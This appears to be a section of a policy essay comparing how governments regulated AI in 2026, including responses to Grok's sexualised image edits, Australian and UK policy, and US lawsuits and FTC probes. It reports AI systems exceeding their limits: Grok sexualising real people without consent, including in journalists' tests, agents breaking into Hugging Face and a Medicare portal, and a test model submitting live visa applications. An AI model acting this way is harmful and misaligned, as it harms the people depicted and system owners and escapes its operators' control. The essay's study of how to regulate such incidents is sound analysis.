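A statute can compel companies that would rather not cooperate. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That may be too little if reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in lost business. By comparison, a fine of 10 percent of worldwide revenue would be $500 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

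### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025 the social network X gave users a quick way to edit posted pictures with Grok. Users found that Grok would put women from ordinary photographs into transparent underwear or sexual poses, and the results often appeared publicly under the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group did not check whether the people pictured had consented or whether the original pictures were already sexual, so this isn't a count of victims, but even if only one image in a hundred was abusive, that would be 30,000 images.

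X and xAI belonged to the same group, so no other company stood between the developer and its users. The group could have changed the model, the filter or the button at any time.

On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. That made abusers easier to identify, but subscribers could still use the tools, and the separate Grok app stayed open to everyone. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well, and that it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

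Reuters journalists tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, often after they had told it that the person did not consent. The tests were small, but they suggest that the announced fix left much of the problem in place.

Governments responded with very different powers.

| Government | What it did in January 2026 | Power behind it |
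|---|---|---|
| Japan | Asked X to improve Grok's safeguards, and announced this on 16 January | AI Promotion Act: investigation and guidance, without fines |
| UK | The regulator Ofcom demanded an explanation on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January | Online Safety Act: fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and court orders to restrict a service |
| EU | Ordered X to keep its documents on 8 January and opened formal proceedings on 26 January | Digital Services Act: fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and interim measures |
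| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January | Authority to cut off access directly |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok in the middle of the month | Authority to cut off access directly |

Japan had the mildest power. Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, the government examines cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can then give companies guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate but sets no penalties. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if X did not improve. The government's request to X therefore relied on the possibility of some other law. Japan does require large platforms to respond promptly to requests to delete harmful posts, but deleting posts doesn't stop the tool from making more pictures.

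Onoda's announcement can't have caused X's main change, which X had announced two days earlier, though officials may have applied pressure in private. The Act let Japan question a foreign company within weeks of the harm, without having to prove that the company had broken any law. If a government has no other power, it can influence the company only if the company cares what the government thinks.

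Malaysia's communications regulator also began by asking for changes, sending notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded effective safeguards. It said X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The regulator then blocked Grok, and restored access on 23 January after X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, with conditions. Blocking is quick and needs no cooperation, but it also stops harmless uses, and it doesn't protect a Malaysian woman from someone who edits her photograph in another country.

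Ofcom could impose much heavier penalties but had to investigate first. The Online Safety Act applies mainly to services where users share content or search for it, so Ofcom could investigate X, but it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app. Westminster Brief records that a minister later told MPs the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content. In February Britain also made it an offence to create or request intimate images of someone without their consent. That offence is aimed at the person making the request, who is much harder to find than xAI.

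The EU had a platform law in force, but its ban on AI systems that generate such images started only eleven months later.

It is hard to tell which of these steps moved X. By the day X announced the wider restriction, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom was investigating, and California's attorney general had just opened an inquiry. Advertisers and the women themselves were also complaining. No authority had yet fined X over the images, so if regulation contributed at all, it did so as a threat. Japan's principles-based Act probably contributed least to that threat.

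### Australia's changes of course

Australia has reversed its policy twice in less than a year. Its former industry minister, Ed Husic, had proposed ten mandatory guardrails that would have required developers to have risk-management plans, testing, complaint mechanisms and third-party assessments. Johnson (2025) reports that the government dropped them when it released its National AI Plan in December 2025. That left existing law and voluntary guidance.

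In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national standards for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, which will coordinate their design. Some of the clearest commitments were about data centres, whose operators would have to underwrite new power supplies. Albanese also promised that no company could train a model on Australian creative works without the creator's consent. These commitments address important questions, but they don't cover what an AI agent does once deployed, such as breaking into a government portal.

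On 21 July the government added a list of safety priorities. One was to legislate a digital duty of care, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026). In late September Australians learned about the Medicare breach. On 10 November the government announced six duties for frontier developers, alongside 18 recommendations it had accepted.

Only a few of Australia's measures are law.

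| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Criminal offences for sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | Enacted |
| Duty to be transparent about automated decisions | Enacted, and starts on 10 December 2026 |
| Guidance on adopting AI responsibly | Voluntary |
| Ten mandatory guardrails | Dropped in December 2025 |
| National AI standards | Announced in July 2026 |
| Digital duty of care | Announced in July 2026 |
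| Six duties for frontier developers | Announced in November 2026 |

A company has to comply with the enacted measures now, but can only prepare for the announced ones. Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* notes that after the July speech the detailed legislative framework was still to come. Clayton Utz expect the standards to change boards' position once Parliament legislates them, because directors will then need evidence of compliance. Until then, a future government could drop the standards as easily as this one dropped the guardrails.

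A bill will also have to define "rapidly" in the government's planned duty to report cybersecurity incidents, since the word could mean within two hours or two weeks. It will need to specify who receives the report and what happens to a company in San Francisco that sends it late. The hardest choice may be whether the duties cover unreleased models, such as the one behind the Medicare breach.

The government also announced its six duties before it had received all the advice it was due, which is understandable after a breach of a government system. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a committee whose wide remit includes the adequacy of existing law. The committee's report was due on 30 November. If existing law already covers part of the problem, as the privacy commissioner has suggested, Parliament should know which part before it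 writes a second law on the same subject.

### What the Commons committee found missing

Britain's government wants an international agreement before it considers an AI bill. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, argues for domestic legislation. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including undefined risk thresholds and weak protection for whistleblowers. Three of the gaps directly concern duties after release.

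Developers have no general obligation to report incidents. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, depends on voluntary cooperation. The committee says this does not guarantee that companies will disclose what goes wrong, and points out that the institute is not a regulator.

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The duty appears to fall on organisations that suffer attacks, as it does in Australia, where OpenAI's system had carried one out. The bill does not yet cover government services, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should. If an AI agent broke into a British equivalent of the Medicare portal, the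 bill as described might not require either the developer or the department to report it.

The committee also found that the government has no adequate power to restrict or halt deployment. If the institute tests a model and considers it dangerous but the developer disagrees, the developer decides under voluntary cooperation. A power to stop deployment would let the state decide, though someone would still have to specify how much evidence it needs and how quickly the developer can appeal. These limits matter because a regulator can also hurt patients by wrongly halting the system that ranks brain scans for 300 hospitals.

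Britain's reach is limited as well. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China. A British order could stop a company from selling access to British customers, much as Malaysia cut off Grok, but not from running the model elsewhere. It would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, so the committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap.

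The committee considers the existing mechanisms for liability and redress inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September. It called the law "patchy and confused" and said that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants to place responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, which is close to Calabresi's test of who can avoid an accident most cheaply.

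The business committee proposes combining several approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, and criminal penalties for misuse. The duty to prevent harm would still be a principle, because "prevent" doesn't specify how many outputs a developer must review, but unlike today's principles it would be law. It might not help the freelancer, since a regulator might fine the developer and leave her without compensation. She would need the digital rights or a right to sue.

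### International agreement first

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the government wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people can control AI and intervene, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the technology serves good purposes. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

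There is a reasonable case for this order. Most of the developers are abroad, as are many of the people who might misuse their models. Britain is about to chair the meetings and has an institute whose expertise other governments want. If it legislated alone, developers might delay releasing their products there, and British firms would face another set of definitions.

The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that the position is weakest on whether developers will go along with the principles. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked Burnham, the prime minister, whether the developers would go along with his principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly and that even they were becoming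 worried about the lack of guardrails. Their worry may well be sincere, but a company can want guardrails in general and still redact the evidence in a particular case.

The timetable is another problem. The G20 summit isn't until November 2027, and Britain would still have to pass a law afterwards because G20 agreements don't bind anyone by themselves. Burnham accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards before the summit. A domestic reporting duty wouldn't conflict with a compact whose guardrails include quick reporting, and Britain could bring it to the summit as a working example.

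Others have lost patience with the approach, and their complaints extend beyond frontier models. In a House of Lords debate in June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one member complained that "wait and see" had produced "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", and mentioned job applicants who never learn that an AI system rejected them. An international compact on keeping humans in control of advanced AI would do very little for those applicants. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) makes the related complaint that the government's approach systematically overlooks human rights.

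### Existing law against OpenAI and Anthropic

Ministers in several countries say that existing law already covers AI. American authorities gave that claim a serious test in 2026.

California's SB 53 was the most specific law available, but according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited in scope, and they left important questions unanswered.

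On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Courts have long experience deciding whether harm was foreseeable, but much less with what a careful developer does when it runs about 1,200 agents at once. Both sides will therefore probably need expert witnesses on what was foreseeable in July 2026.

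The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has been using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

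Existing law can reach these companies and compel them to hand over documents that no voluntary investigator could demand. How regulators could use those documents is less clear. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The obvious victim of the July break-in was a company, so injury to consumers may be hard to show.

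A deception claim is easier to make when a developer promised safeguards it did not have. This gives voluntary commitments some legal force, because a company that publishes a safety policy can face legal action for ignoring it. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid accountability by staying silent.

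The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order can be detailed, with audits and reports for up to twenty years, but it binds only that company, and other developers who read it have to guess what the FTC would expect of them.

The other weakness is that lawsuits are slow. California sued four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. A lawsuit can punish carelessness and perhaps deter it, but Hugging Face needed to know in July which of its servers the agents had entered.

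Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the White House responded after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load, and no harm resulted. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices on preparing for and responding to incidents. Hoefer describes no deadline or penalty.

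On this evidence, existing law works well when regulators want to question a company after a notorious failure, but it does little to make companies report obscure ones. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state. The most urgent choice may be what to do about a threshold that did not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year.

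### Which principles to turn into rules

That missed threshold is also the best recent argument for keeping principles flexible. California's legislators tried to define the incidents that mattered, and within a year agents did something alarming that the definition didn't cover. The Online Safety Act had a similar gap with the standalone Grok app. A regulator applying a broad principle, such as "report serious failures promptly", could have covered both cases without waiting for an amendment.

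But Japan had a broad law that applied to Grok in every form, yet the government could only make requests under it. A legislature can make a law both broad and binding, as the EU has done with its new ban covering intimate images. For incident reports, a law could combine a broad trigger, such as any unauthorised access by a developer's agent, with a fixed deadline of 72 hours. This would probably produce many trivial reports in the first year, which the regulator could reduce by raising the threshold once it had seen some.

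Another argument for restraint is that compulsion could discourage cooperation. The AI Security Institute gets early access to models because developers choose to give it, and a company facing a fine might have its lawyers deal with the institute instead of its engineers, who talk more freely. This is a fair worry about badly designed duties, but British banks talk to the FCA constantly although it can fine them and ban their managers, and probably partly because it has those powers. Parliament could also keep the institute as a testing body and give the power to punish to another body.

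The case for rules is stronger when companies can gain an advantage over competitors by staying silent. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its problem with the visa applications and was in the headlines for a week. A rival with the same problem could have said nothing. If every developer has to report, an honest one is no longer at a disadvantage for disclosing first. The best objection is that the developer with the best monitoring will still report the most incidents, and so may look the most dangerous. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by publishing how each incident was discovered and by asking developers with very few reports how hard they looked for incidents.

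Rules also help people who have no lawyer. With an eight-week deadline, the freelancer can tell when the lender's reply to her complaint is late. If the standard were only "timely", she couldn't. A lender can still meet a deadline with an empty letter, and Hamburg's authority needed the GDPR's open-ended requirement of "meaningful" information to fine the financial company for its boilerplate.
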